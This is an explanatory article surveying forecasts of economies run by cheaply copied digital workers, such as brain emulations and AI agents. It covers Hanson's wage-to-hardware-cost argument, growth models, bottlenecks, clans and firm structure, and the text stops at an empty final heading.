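# Forecasts of Economies Built on Copied Digital Workers

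## What is an economy of copied workers?

An economy of copied workers is a hypothetical economy in which software does most of the work and the owner of a trained worker can copy it, along with its skills. Writers have described such economies since the 1990s. Some imagine the workers as emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, and others as descendants of today's AI models. Both groups start from the fact that training the first worker is expensive but copying it is cheap, and they draw conclusions about wages, the size and number of firms, and the kind of worker that would come to fill those firms.

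### What a firm can copy

A human firm can already copy its documents and software, but not its workers. A restaurant chain opening a new branch can send over the recipes, till software and closing instructions at almost no cost. It cannot send the head chef without taking her away from the first kitchen. The branch has to hire and train another cook, who will arrive with his own habits. Some of what made the first kitchen good was never written down, such as which supplier needs watching and when to ignore the recipe.

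The essayist Gwern Branwen used this limit to explain why the best companies do not clone themselves and take over every market. Companies vary and compete, he wrote, but they are "made of people, not interchangeable, easily copied widgets". In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes this remark and argues that the limit disappears once the workers are software. A firm could then copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together.

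In his talk *The Age of Em*, which shares its title with his book, the economist Robin Hanson said that any worker who is a computer file can in principle last forever and can travel around the world at the speed of light. Hanson (1994) had pointed out much earlier, in *If Uploads Come First*, that copies of a brain emulation need no raising or professional training and can start work at once.

Hanson's example in the 1994 essay is a contract lawyer who agrees to let someone pay for a copy of her. The copy has the same memories and legal skill, but the original keeps her job, spouse and paintings, so the copy has to find work and build a life from scratch. From then on, the two have different experiences and start to become less alike. Hanson added that in most jobs people learn chiefly by watching and working with colleagues, so even a highly skilled copy would need time to settle into a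 new post.

### Emulations and AI agents

An emulation, or "em" (called an "upload" in older writing), is software that reproduces the signal processing of one particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Hanson explained the idea to the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, by comparing it to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can study the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that behaves the same way. Or she can write an emulator, which lets the new machine run the old program as the old machine did, and move the program across without understanding it.

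Doing this for a brain would take cheap and powerful computers, a scan fine enough to record which cells connect to which, and a model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. None of the three was good enough when Hanson gave the interview, but he thought they probably would be within about a century.

An AI agent is built around an AI model that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, rather than from copying a particular person. The agent uses the model to carry out a task over many steps, operating software, checking its results and trying again when something fails, whereas a chatbot built on such a model answers a question and stops. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) compared GPT-4, then a leading model, to a clever new hire who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents. He expected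 later systems to become what he called drop-in remote workers, AI agents that can take over remote jobs as new employees would, without the firm reorganising the work around them.

A "copied digital worker" is any software worker that its owner can duplicate with its skills intact. The term covers both emulations and AI models, which differ in ways that affect the forecasts. An emulation would have roughly the desires and mental habits of the human it came from. Hanson also assumes that nobody knows how to edit one, so its owner can only switch it on or off, copy it, erase it, or run it faster or slower. Engineers can retrain an AI model, so Patel assumes that his AI workers can change in ways that Hanson's emulations cannot.

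### What the second copy costs

Copying a digital worker's file costs almost nothing, but the owner has to pay for each copy's computer hardware, electricity and cooling for as long as it works. Training is a separate expense that the owner pays once.

Each human accountant has to be educated separately, but a software accountant can be trained once and copied, which spreads the training cost over all the copies. In an invented example, training a software tax accountant costs $50 million and running one copy for a year costs $10,000. If the owner runs a single copy for a year, it costs $50.01 million. If the owner runs 10,000 copies, each costs $15,000, of which $5,000 is its share of the training cost. With a million copies, that share falls to $50, and nearly all of the cost of each copy is the cost of running it.

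Hanson compared copied labour to software in 1994, and expected its sellers to charge well above the cost of one more copy, as software companies do, to recover what they had spent on training. Patel adds that because a firm can spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, it can afford to train them far more deeply than it would ever train one employee, to the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field.

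Patel also writes that an extra copy of a star engineer would cost "pennies". That is a fair estimate for duplicating the file but a doubtful one for running the copy, since he also imagines, in the same essay, Google spending $100 billion a year on computing power for a single AI chief executive.

Hanson expects emulated minds to grow inflexible after long experience, as older people and old software do, so owners would have to go back to a version saved at a younger age and train it again. Owners also need to guard the file, because anyone who steals it has the trained worker too.

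### The forecasts in order

In a 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson argued that emulations might arrive before human-level AI if such AI proved very hard to design. He argued that cheap copying would then cause a population explosion among emulations and a steep fall in wages.

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, concluded that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He had given a seminar on the same pressures in Oxford that January, and the abstract of Shulman (2010), *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extends the argument to any intelligent software that its owners can copy cheaply.

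The fullest account is Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which works out the emulation scenario in detail, from the cooling of cities to law and romance. A revised paperback in 2018 added 18% more text. In a recording titled *The Age of EM* (2026), he still presents the scenario, at a meeting in Puerto Rico. Aschenbrenner described the drop-in remote worker in June 2024. In 2025, Patel sketched a firm whose workers and managers are all AI systems, an idea he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

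Hanson's book assumed that emulations would come well before human-level AI, a premise the two later forecasts drop. He had asked researchers with at least 20 years in their part of AI how far it had moved towards human abilities in that time, and they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Language models have since made that estimate look far too slow. Aschenbrenner likened the gain over the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. The workers he and Patel describe don't need brain scans and could arrive much sooner.

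### Scenarios and probabilities

In his talk, Hanson described three ways of writing about the future. A writer can extend current trends, such as falling fertility; try to predict when a disruptive technology will arrive and what it will cost; or assume the technology exists and work out how the rest of the world would change. Hanson thinks people neglect the third because technologists tend not to believe that social scientists know anything.

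In The Age of Em, Robin Hanson assumes that emulations exist and are cheap, then applies results that most specialists already accept in physics, economics, sociology and other fields. When a question gets hard he moves on to the next, which he compares to looking for lost keys under the lamppost. He assumes many buyers and sellers, little regulation and nobody in charge. He describes the world after people have grown used to emulations, because behaviour during a transition is harder to predict.

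The method lets a reader find the assumption behind a conclusion and change it. But many conclusions fail if an assumption they share is wrong. Hanson concedes, for example, that strong global coordination to restrict copying could prevent the mass creation of emulations that most of the book depends on, though he thinks such coordination would be hard to manage.

The result is a conditional scenario, which describes what would happen if something else happened first. It can be sound even if that condition is never met. A prediction would also have to give the probability of the condition. When Horgan asked whether the book was a prediction or a thought experiment, Hanson answered that the scenario might never happen, but that any scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves a book.

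Hanson has also given higher figures. *Why Age of Em Will Happen* quotes two estimates from his book. He expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations given his key assumptions, and to at least 5% without assuming them. Both figures are minimums, so they only roughly imply that the assumptions have about one chance in six of holding. He then raised the 5% figure to 80%, arguing that emulated brains could compete with other software for a long time once both ran on the same hardware. But the bet he offers in support starts counting only when emulations are as cheap as the median human worker. The 80% therefore leaves out the chance that cheap emulations never come, which makes it closer to a conditional estimate than he suggests.

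Patel is 25% sure that his essay "roughly describes" how firms would work once artificial general intelligence exists, by which he means AI that can do basically anything a human can. This estimate is also conditional, so someone who accepts it and thinks such AI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date should see a 15% chance that it arrives by then and leads to Patel's kind of firm. Aschenbrenner was mainly forecasting the arrival of such AI. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) highlighted his view that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027, though he warned that the error bars were large. Either man's forecast could be right even if the other's is wrong.

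### Founding, selection, inheritance and diversity

The forecasts also make claims about several quantities that are easy to confuse. One is the founding rate, which is the number of new firms per existing firm in a given period. If a town has 200 restaurants and 20 new ones open in a year, the founding rate is 10% a year. A new branch of an existing chain does not count because it is not a new firm.

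Selection intensity is how far selection shifts the average of a trait before the survivors pass anything on. It is measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely a group spreads around its average. Suppose customers at the town's restaurants wait 20 minutes for food on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes between restaurants. A hard winter closes many of the slow restaurants, and the average wait at the survivors is 18 minutes. Selection has shifted the average by 2 minutes, or 0.4 standard deviations.

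Whether the improvement lasts depends on inheritance fidelity, which is how closely a new firm or branch resembles the one it came from. If cooks leave the quick restaurants to open their own, and diners at the new places wait as long as diners across town did before the winter, fidelity is low and the town soon loses the improvement.

Worker diversity is how much workers differ in their knowledge, methods and errors, regardless of how many there are. Ten cooks who learned from the same teacher may all forget the same allergen, which three cooks from different kitchens would be more likely to catch.

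A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Perfect copying would raise inheritance fidelity but might lower the founding rate, because a firm that can duplicate its best team may grow and leave no room for new firms. Patel himself asks why there would be any other firms. Accurate copying can also weaken selection. If all the restaurants in the town were identical, which ones closed in a hard winter would depend on luck, and the average wait would not change.

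The diversity of a copied workforce depends on whom its owners choose to copy. A thousand copies of one person share the same blind spots, while a hundred copies of a mixed team of ten preserve the differences within the team. Hanson expected sameness to be a disadvantage in creative work and perhaps an advantage in contract law, where clients value a standard product with a known reputation.

Copies also change after they are made. Shulman described a way to prevent this by replacing each copy, after a short period of work, with a fresh one from the same saved state. Hanson guessed that a person with a million copies would try even harder to be different from the rest. If owners let copies live long enough, a workforce that started out identical could become fairly varied.

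## Why would wages fall to the cost of hardware?

Today, a lawyer who will work for half the usual pay has little effect on what other lawyers earn, because she can fill only one job. If she could be copied, her copies could fill thousands. Hanson's argument about wages depends on that difference, and it works even if most people refuse to be copied.

### From one copy to a falling wage

The contract lawyer in Hanson's 1994 essay has no strong feelings about whether the world contains more people like her. When someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she considers only whether the copy's life would be worth living. Hanson supposes she agrees to be copied if the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

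If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its computer and body, repay the loan from its wages and still find life worth living. The lawyer therefore doesn't need anyone to donate the money. Hanson also considers the lawyer's feelings about the copies. She may enjoy their company and dislike competing with them for work. Those feelings raise or lower the income at which she would agree to be copied, but some such income still exists.

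If a lawyer agrees to be copied, her copies share her values and will agree to further copying on about the same terms, so the copying continues until lawyers' pay falls to the lowest she will accept. In an invented example, a city has work for 10,000 contract lawyers at 100 an hour, and only three of them are willing to be copied. Ana agrees to it as long as her copies can earn at least 40 an hour, Ben at least 25 and Carla at least 20. Copies of all three take jobs until pay falls to 40, when Ana stops, and Ben stops at 25. Pay then falls to 20 if Carla's copies compete with one another, but they can hold it at about 25 if they agree to stop copying themselves, because Ben would start again if pay rose above that.

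The 9,997 lawyers who refused cannot prevent this. Most of them lose their jobs. The total number of working lawyers still rises, because more people will hire a lawyer at 20 an hour than at 100, but most of the new lawyers are copies of Carla. If everyone in a profession refused, that would only delay the change, since copies of workers from other trades could borrow money to retrain and enter it. Hanson thought jobs that need an ordinary body would last longer, so he expected janitors to be safe for longer than programmers.

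### Hardware, training and a rival

Hanson later put the result as a formula, in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* The wage for each kind of job falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware for one emulation, plus the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra payoff would get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Per hour of work, that is

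wage = h + T / (N × H) + p

where h is the hourly cost of hardware, T the cost of training, N the number of copies, H the hours each copy works and p the extra payoff.

Suppose hardware costs 1 an hour, training costs 100,000 and each copy works 2,000 hours. With ten copies, training adds 5 an hour and the wage is 6 before the extra payoff. With a million copies, training adds only 0.00005 an hour.

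The extra payoff arises because a clan, Hanson's word for all the copies of one person, can charge more than its costs if it has no rival. Suppose a market employs ten copies and a second clan expects to win half of it. The newcomer has to recover its 100,000 from five copies, which takes 10 an hour above the cost of hardware, so the first clan can charge almost 11 without attracting a rival. In a market for a million copies, the newcomer needs only 0.0001 an hour above the cost of hardware, so the first clan can charge almost nothing beyond that cost.

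Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, described another limit on pay. Some emulations might let anyone copy them, and the copies would do almost any job for whoever paid for their hardware. Other workers could then charge more than the cost of their hardware only for what they did better than those copies.

In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to lie within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its utilities once emulations of 1,000 people compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available. If hardware costs 1 an hour, pay would go up to about 4, with the ten-copy specialists among the exceptions. The exact thresholds matter less than whether each kind of job has at least two able competitors.

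Hanson calls these wages near subsistence. For an emulation, subsistence means paying for computing, power and cooling, so a poor emulation need not go hungry or fall ill. A human could not live on the same pay. The formula gives the price of the work but doesn't determine whether the emulation or an owner keeps the money.

### Cartels, bans and taxes

Hanson wrote that "even a few" willing copiers would be enough, and explained in a footnote that by "a few" he meant enough to prevent a conspiracy to keep wages high. In the city of lawyers, Ana, Ben and Carla would all gain by agreeing to stop copying when pay reached 90. Three clans can make such a deal much more easily than 10,000 separate lawyers. Hanson thought that if scanning were very expensive, copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost every kind of job, so early on only a few clans might need to agree.

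But a high wage also rewards anyone who breaks the agreement. If the wage were 90 an hour and hardware cost 1 an hour, a fourth clan that placed 1,000 copies for 2,000 hours each would make 178 million after paying for hardware, on training that cost 100,000. To last, the cartel would have to include nearly everyone who could learn the job, or control access to scanning.

Hanson told io9 that a minimum wage could keep wages up, but that it would put the places that adopted it at a disadvantage, and that employers would evade it with hidden copies unless enforcement was draconian. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he similarly predicted that bans would lead to a sprawling black market in cheap robots unless they were enforced globally.

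Hanson may underrate how hard the copies would be to hide. A single hidden copy would not affect the general wage, and the millions that would affect it would need a lot of hardware, power and cooling. In the emulation cities he describes, cooling pipes take up roughly half the volume.

Hanson would rather governments taxed copies than banned them, and gave the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. In his formula, a tax on each hour of a copy's work has the same effect as more expensive hardware. With a tax of 3 an hour, wages would stop falling at about 4 instead of 1, and copying would continue.

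### Growth when factories make workers

The economy can grow even as wages fall. If each worker's pay falls from 100 to 2 while the number of workers rises a thousandfold, total pay rises twentyfold. Hanson expects the number of workers to rise so fast because factories would make them.

In his 2012 talk, Hanson pointed out that a person with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than a person with 500, which economists call diminishing returns. In his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he argues that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but that the extra machines are of little use without extra people to work with them. Most growth today therefore has to come from innovation. If factories could make substitutes for almost all workers, each new batch of machines would come with the workers to run it.

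The simplest version of this is the AK model, in which output equals a constant, A, times the amount of capital, K. Doubling capital always doubles output, so capital no longer has diminishing returns, and the economy can grow as fast as it can turn output into more capital.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a more cautious model, which keeps some diminishing returns. With the numbers he chose, output is

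Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

where A is now the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Today people can build more K and M but cannot manufacture L. Doubling K and M alone raises output by about 43%. If machines can do the work in L as well, doubling all three raises output by about 71%. In the AK model the figure would be 100%.

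Hanson assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35% a year. Steady growth before machine intelligence is then

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.52) = about 4.3% a year.

Once machines can do the work, labour's 0.25 moves over to computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.77) = about 45% a year.

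The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Replacing a slowly growing human workforce with machines whose price falls quickly would by itself raise growth to about 22%, and the weaker diminishing returns roughly double that. Wages halve every two years along with the price of computers, although people who own a steady share of the capital can still get richer.

If customers insist on humans for some services, and those jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it. Hanson also modeled machines taking over one kind of job after another. Under his assumptions, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years.

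He calls the estimates conservative because they leave out any effect of faster growth on technology. When he lets technology improve with production experience, moving less than 0.01 of labour's exponent to computers cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving slightly more leaves no steady growth rate. Results this sensitive to a small change are weak evidence about the actual speed of growth. The main version also assumes that new capital is ready for use at once and never wears out, which raises growth.

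### Where the monthly doubling comes from

An economy that doubles every 18 months grows by a little under 60% in a year. The book uses a doubling time of one month, which would multiply the economy by 4,096 in a year, so the one-month figure cannot come from the growth model. Hanson bases it on how fast factories might copy themselves and on past changes in the pace of growth.

Hanson's argument about factories uses a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. He reasons, in a passage quoted in the economist Bryan Caplan's 2016 review for Econlib, that the printer could reproduce itself in a week if the other half took as long, and in five weeks if it took ten times as long. The time for the other half is a guess. An emulation economy would also most need to multiply computer hardware, and a printer that makes half of its own parts is a poor guide to that.

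Robots are a closer comparison. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and 570,000 robotic arms, with output doubling every eight years. The humanoid trend starts from a tiny base, and both rates also reflect customer demand, so factories might increase production faster if robots could do nearly any job.

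Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* covers that case and suggests that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. But the last of its three stages relies on nanotechnology, machines that build things on a very small scale. With today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour to direct the work, it tentatively puts the doubling time for robots at around a year, which is much closer to the doubling time in Hanson's growth model than to the one in his book.

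The historical argument compares growth rates across eras. According to IEEE Spectrum, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and then 60-fold with industry. Hanson concludes that another such change would bring a doubling time of a week to a month. His own figures give a slower range of about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). An economy that doubled every three months would grow 16-fold in a year, far less than the 4,096-fold growth from monthly doubling.

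Two past changes are also very little to extrapolate from. In the growth paper, Hanson cited an earlier projection of the same kind, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one or two years. This had not happened by December 2026. That is only mild evidence against the method, because a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date, and Hanson used another comparison in IEEE Spectrum to get a date of around 2075.

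### Bottlenecks

In his review, Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, regulation, natural resources and suitable locations. If emulations were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate, so that the economy doubled about every seven or eight years instead of every 15. In *Hanson's Predictions*, which checks five random pages of the book, he takes "much faster" growth to mean a few extra percentage points a year.

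Caplan doesn't estimate how long any of these bottlenecks would last, and his low figure comes mostly from his view that fantastic claims are nearly always false. A year's wait for planning permission would rule out monthly doubling but still allow growth several times faster than today's. When asked in 2012 whether such rapid change might tear society apart, Hanson replied that growth can go only as fast as people can handle, and that he assumed they would find ways to adapt.

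Economists who model AI often treat bottlenecks as "weak links", tasks that hold back total output however well everything else goes. Suppose an economy needs two tasks and its output is 1 / (1/x + 1/y), where x and y are the amounts of each. With one unit of each, output is 0.5. Raising x to 100 while y stays at 1 raises output to 0.99, and no increase in x could bring it above 1.

Hanson's growth model has no such ceiling because enough computers can always make up for scarce human work in his equation. Keeping some jobs for humans therefore only lengthened the doubling time from 18 months to 27. If weak links strongly limit output, the same few jobs could eventually slow growth to the pace of the humans doing them.

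Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a weak-links model to the American economy. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry did, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year. They call this step "heroic" and describe their numbers as preliminary.

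Much of the disagreement with more optimistic forecasters is about how soon the last weak links will disappear. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes this disagreement largely to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30%, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years, and bottlenecks did not prevent it as long as automation kept spreading fast enough.

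This dispute matters less for emulations than for AI models. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson pictured jobs as a landscape and machines as a rising sea that floods the easy jobs first. Emulations would have roughly human abilities at most tasks, so once they became cheap enough, the sea would cover a wide plateau of jobs almost at once. AI models may be excellent at one task and poor at the next, which leaves human weak links in place for longer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last of these will be checking the machines' work, and that if essential human oversight made up 1% of the work, it could hold back an economy that had automated the other 99%. An emulation of a trusted auditor could do some of that checking, if people trusted the copy as much as the original.

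Physical work could be a bottleneck for both. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, humans keep working however much computing power there is. If such tasks can be automated but require a very large amount of computing power, humans can keep working while computing power is limited.

### What an hour of computing is worth

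Wages that match the cost of hardware need not be low. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where computers can do every kind of work at some finite cost and computing power keeps growing. In the model, human wages settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If the computing power needed to replace an hour of a nurse's work could produce $30 worth of goods elsewhere, a human nurse can earn up to $30 an hour.

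In Restrepo's model, human wages end up higher on average than before such AI existed, although their share of total income shrinks towards zero. In Hanson's model, wages fall with computer prices. The results differ because Restrepo lets output grow in proportion to computing power, so each unit of computing keeps its value, while Hanson's model has diminishing returns, so each extra machine worker adds less output than the one before.

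Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a reason to expect Hanson's result. If an essential input is scarce and investment cannot quickly increase it, a growing number of AI workers must share it, and each one produces less. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI worker, which is probably less than a human needs to live. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) also finds that wages could rise or fall, depending on natural resources, returns to scale and the kind of technology people develop.

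A shortage of computers would have the opposite effect. The first term in Hanson's formula is the rent on hardware, which can stay far above the cost of making it while factories cannot keep up with demand. If the hardware for one emulation rented for 40 an hour, a contract lawyer's pay could not stay below 40, even if Carla would accept 20. Most of the money would go to the hardware's owner.

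## Who would be copied, and what firms would they form?

In the city of lawyers, Carla's copies took most of the work because she would accept the lowest pay. If several lawyers are all willing to work for about the cost of their hardware, clients will prefer the one who gets the most done in an hour on the same machine.

Suppose Dora drafts 103 contracts in the time Carla needs for 100. Carla still gets work if both are human, because Dora doesn't have time for every client. But if both are emulations, every client can have a copy of Dora, so her 3% lead could win her copies the whole market unless Carla charges less.

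### The best of ten billion

The best candidate's lead over the average candidate depends on how many candidates there are and how widely their abilities vary. Suppose ability at a job follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. Only one person in 1,000 is then more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, so 3.1 is a rough estimate for the best of 1,000 people. Across many groups of 1,000, the average for the best person is slightly higher, about 3.2, because the top person is occasionally far ahead of everyone else.

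In *Boost For Being Best*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson puts the figure at about 6.4 for ten billion people, and it is almost the same for today's population of roughly eight billion. Assuming that productivity varies as wages do today, he concludes that the best person in the world at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person. This implies that each standard deviation multiplies output by about 1.26, the factor used to calculate the last column of this table.

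| Number of candidates | Average position of the best, in standard deviations above the mean | Output compared with the median person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 times |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.1 times |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 3.1 times |
| 10 billion | 6.4 | 4.4 times |

Expanding the pool from 1,000 candidates to ten billion makes it ten million times larger but only doubles the best candidate's distance from the mean. An owner who could scan only a few thousand volunteers would therefore get much of the benefit of a larger pool.

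The post also says that one person in ten billion is at least six standard deviations above the mean, but in a normal distribution the share is about one in a billion. That would be about eight people alive today.

Eight people are too few to check the curve properly that far out. A normal distribution arises when many small, independent influences add up. If talents multiply one another's effect, as when a lawyer's legal knowledge is worth more because she also writes clearly, the best people will be further ahead than the curve predicts. Hanson expects most traits to have thicker tails of this kind. Some jobs instead have a ceiling, such as bookkeeping, where nobody can improve on making no mistakes.

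Owners also have to find the best person, and exam results and past employment are imperfect guides. If their measure has a correlation of 0.5 with job performance, the person who scores highest out of ten billion will on average perform only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, no better than the true best of 1,000 people. Owners could improve on this by scanning several promising people and trying out a copy of each.

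### What the best clan can charge

The best clan of copies can charge extra for its lead over the second best, even when competition is fierce. If a copy of Dora does 3% more work an hour than a copy of Carla, a client will pay up to 3% more an hour for her. Hanson estimates that among ten billion people, the best leads the second best by 0.147 standard deviations on average, which is worth just over 3% in output. The second best leads the third by only about half as much.

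He imagines the best clan taking its premium as time off, which comes to 20 minutes in a ten-hour working day. If the two best clans agreed on wages and competed only with the third, the best could take 30 minutes off and the second best 10.

Thicker tails in the distribution of ability would raise the premium. Hanson points out that over 11 years, each of the five richest people on Earth was on average about 10% richer than the next, and a lead that size would allow a worker an hour off each day. But fortunes grow through luck and reinvestment as well as skill, so the gaps between them are probably larger than the gaps between workers.

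The blog Bayesian Investor, reviewing the book, asked whether wages "somewhat close" to subsistence meant 1% above it or 50%, and said the difference felt important. An unsigned reply, apparently from Hanson, guessed that 10% would be typical. A 10% premium is more than the best clan's average lead alone would support, but far below the factor of four the book allows.

### A thousand clans or a few hundred

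By the same arithmetic, very few clans would do all the work in any one job. The thousandth-best lawyer among ten billion people is about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. With Hanson's figures, she would still get about a quarter less done than the best lawyer, so nobody would hire her copies at the same price. Many clans could survive only if there were many kinds of job that rewarded different abilities, or if employers avoided depending on one clan.

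Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members he compares to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. But he told Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that only a few hundred human types would supply most of the world's labour, much as a few suppliers dominate most industries today. He again spoke of a few hundred people on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show.

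These numbers are best read as rough orders of magnitude, because none of them comes from a calculation of how many different talents the economy needs. With ten billion emulations, 1,000 clans would average ten million members each, and 300 clans would average 33 million. The difference hardly affects wages, since two able rivals for each job are enough to keep wages competitive, but 300 clans could form a cartel more easily than 1,000.

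The top 1,000 clans are a different group from the 1,000 scanned people in Hanson's argument about wages. The clans have won a worldwide contest, while the scanned people could be almost anyone able to do the work.

Being common is an advantage in itself. Hanson expects each leading clan to go by a single name, such as "John", to know the other leading clans well, and to discriminate against rarer ones. An employer who has worked with hundreds of Johns knows what the next one will be like. In the book's chapter *Variations*, he expects the top few clans to slowly take a larger share of jobs and capital, partly because employers keep learning which clans are best at which jobs.

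### First scans and later ones

The first emulations would come from a pool much smaller than ten billion people. Hanson expects early scans to destroy the original brain, so companies could scan only people who accept that, live where it is legal and are known to them. A company that has spent billions on the technology will also want workers it can rent out at once. He therefore expects companies to first scan people at the peak of their careers in occupations with many customers, such as software engineering or law. Chief executives would be less attractive because few firms need one.

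Skilled 50-year-olds may lose this early lead once most work takes place among emulations, because they would have to learn new ways of working. Hanson expects owners to switch quickly to younger people who learn more easily. He told Fitch that companies might ask the parents of very promising children for permission to scan the children destructively. Most later emulations would then remember a short human childhood followed by a long life as software.

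An early clan is more likely to keep its work in a small market. A newcomer who is 3% better than a clan charging 1 an hour offers clients an extra 0.03 for each hour of work. With the training costs in the earlier example, that gain would easily cover the newcomer's training in a market for a million copies, so the newcomer could displace the older clan. In a market for ten copies, the gain would fall far short, and the older clan would keep the work because it has already paid for its training.

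Training also allows a second round of selection, among copies of the same person. If a clan trains 100 copies of one young emulation in different ways, the best will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the typical trainee, and the clan can copy that one. The best trainee's advantage grows as the trainees vary more, so Hanson expects owners to want trainees who turn out very differently but finished workers who perform reliably.

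Training all 100 at 100,000 each costs ten million. Spread over a million copies working 2,000 hours each, that is 0.005 units an hour, but with only ten copies it would be 500. Clans with large markets could afford this kind of search, but specialists could not.

### What a clan does

Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people trust their families or even an identical twin. In his forecast, each clan acts as a unit in finance, legal liability, politics, wage bargaining and shopping. A young John who needs expensive training can borrow from the other Johns, who know better than any bank how someone with his mind tends to turn out. If one John steals from a client, the whole clan is liable. Clients may also suspect the other Johns of the same weakness, so the clan has good reason to keep its members honest.

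The clan has to stop its members from undercutting one another's wages. If each copy of Dora competed separately for work, her pay would fall to the cost of hardware, even though no other lawyer could match her. The clan would then have no money for training and marketing. Hanson concludes in his post on the best clans that clans unable to agree on wages would disappear for this reason.

Clans would also try to prevent jealousy. Hanson suggested to Fitch that they might keep members from seeing each other at all and use a voice in the ear to give them advice based on what had happened to similar copies. These measures would not settle whether members would share the clan's aims.

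A clan's success mostly increases its membership rather than its members' pay. In *Em Redistribution*, another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson distinguishes inequality in what the average member earns from inequality in the size and resources of clans. Wages near subsistence leave little room for average earnings to differ. One clan might have a billion members and another a thousand, with members of both earning about the same.

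Caplan doubts that clans would form. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he argues that emulations would behave more like robots and belong to their human owners' teams. If he is right, somebody else would have to do much of what Hanson assigns to the clan. A company that owned every copy of Dora could set one price for her work, pay for her training and take responsibility for any damage she did. If many companies owned copies of her, they would undercut one another until the premium disappeared.

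### Firms and the clans that own them

Hanson expects firms of emulations to be larger and better managed than today's. They would put more effort into coordination, give workers more specific roles, and focus more on cost and less on novelty.

Part of the reason is that managers can run faster than their staff. Hanson expects speeds to cluster into classes, each about eight times as fast as the one below. A manager running eight times as fast as the staff could fit eight times as many meetings into a day if each worker sped up for the meeting. The hardware would cost about eight times as much, so a faster manager makes sense only if one well-informed manager does better than eight ordinary ones who have to keep each other informed. That seems likely for work that requires someone to see how all the parts fit together.

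Hanson expects these firms to have higher market shares but lower markups, the margin between price and cost. This combination is slightly unusual, because a firm with a large market share can often raise its prices. He expects emulations to be poor and to want fewer varieties of each product, which favours a few sellers with low prices. Clans that buy for millions of members would also be well informed about prices. But markups stay low only if another firm can enter when they rise. Copying helps a new firm hire a skilled workforce quickly, but it also helps the existing firm grow, so it is less certain that markups would be low than that firms would be large.

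Clans would buy shares in the firms where their members work. In an invented example, a worker can earn a bonus of 100 by manipulating a sales target, which costs the firm 1,000. A worwho owns no shares gains by doing this. But if his clan owns 20% of the firm, the clan loses 200 on its shares while he gains 100, so it will want to stop him.

Hanson argues that these stakes, together with clan reputations, would let firms and clans trust each other more. A firm could then ask its workers to learn methods that would be of little use elsewhere, and workers could spend less effort looking good in evaluations.

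### Copying whole teams

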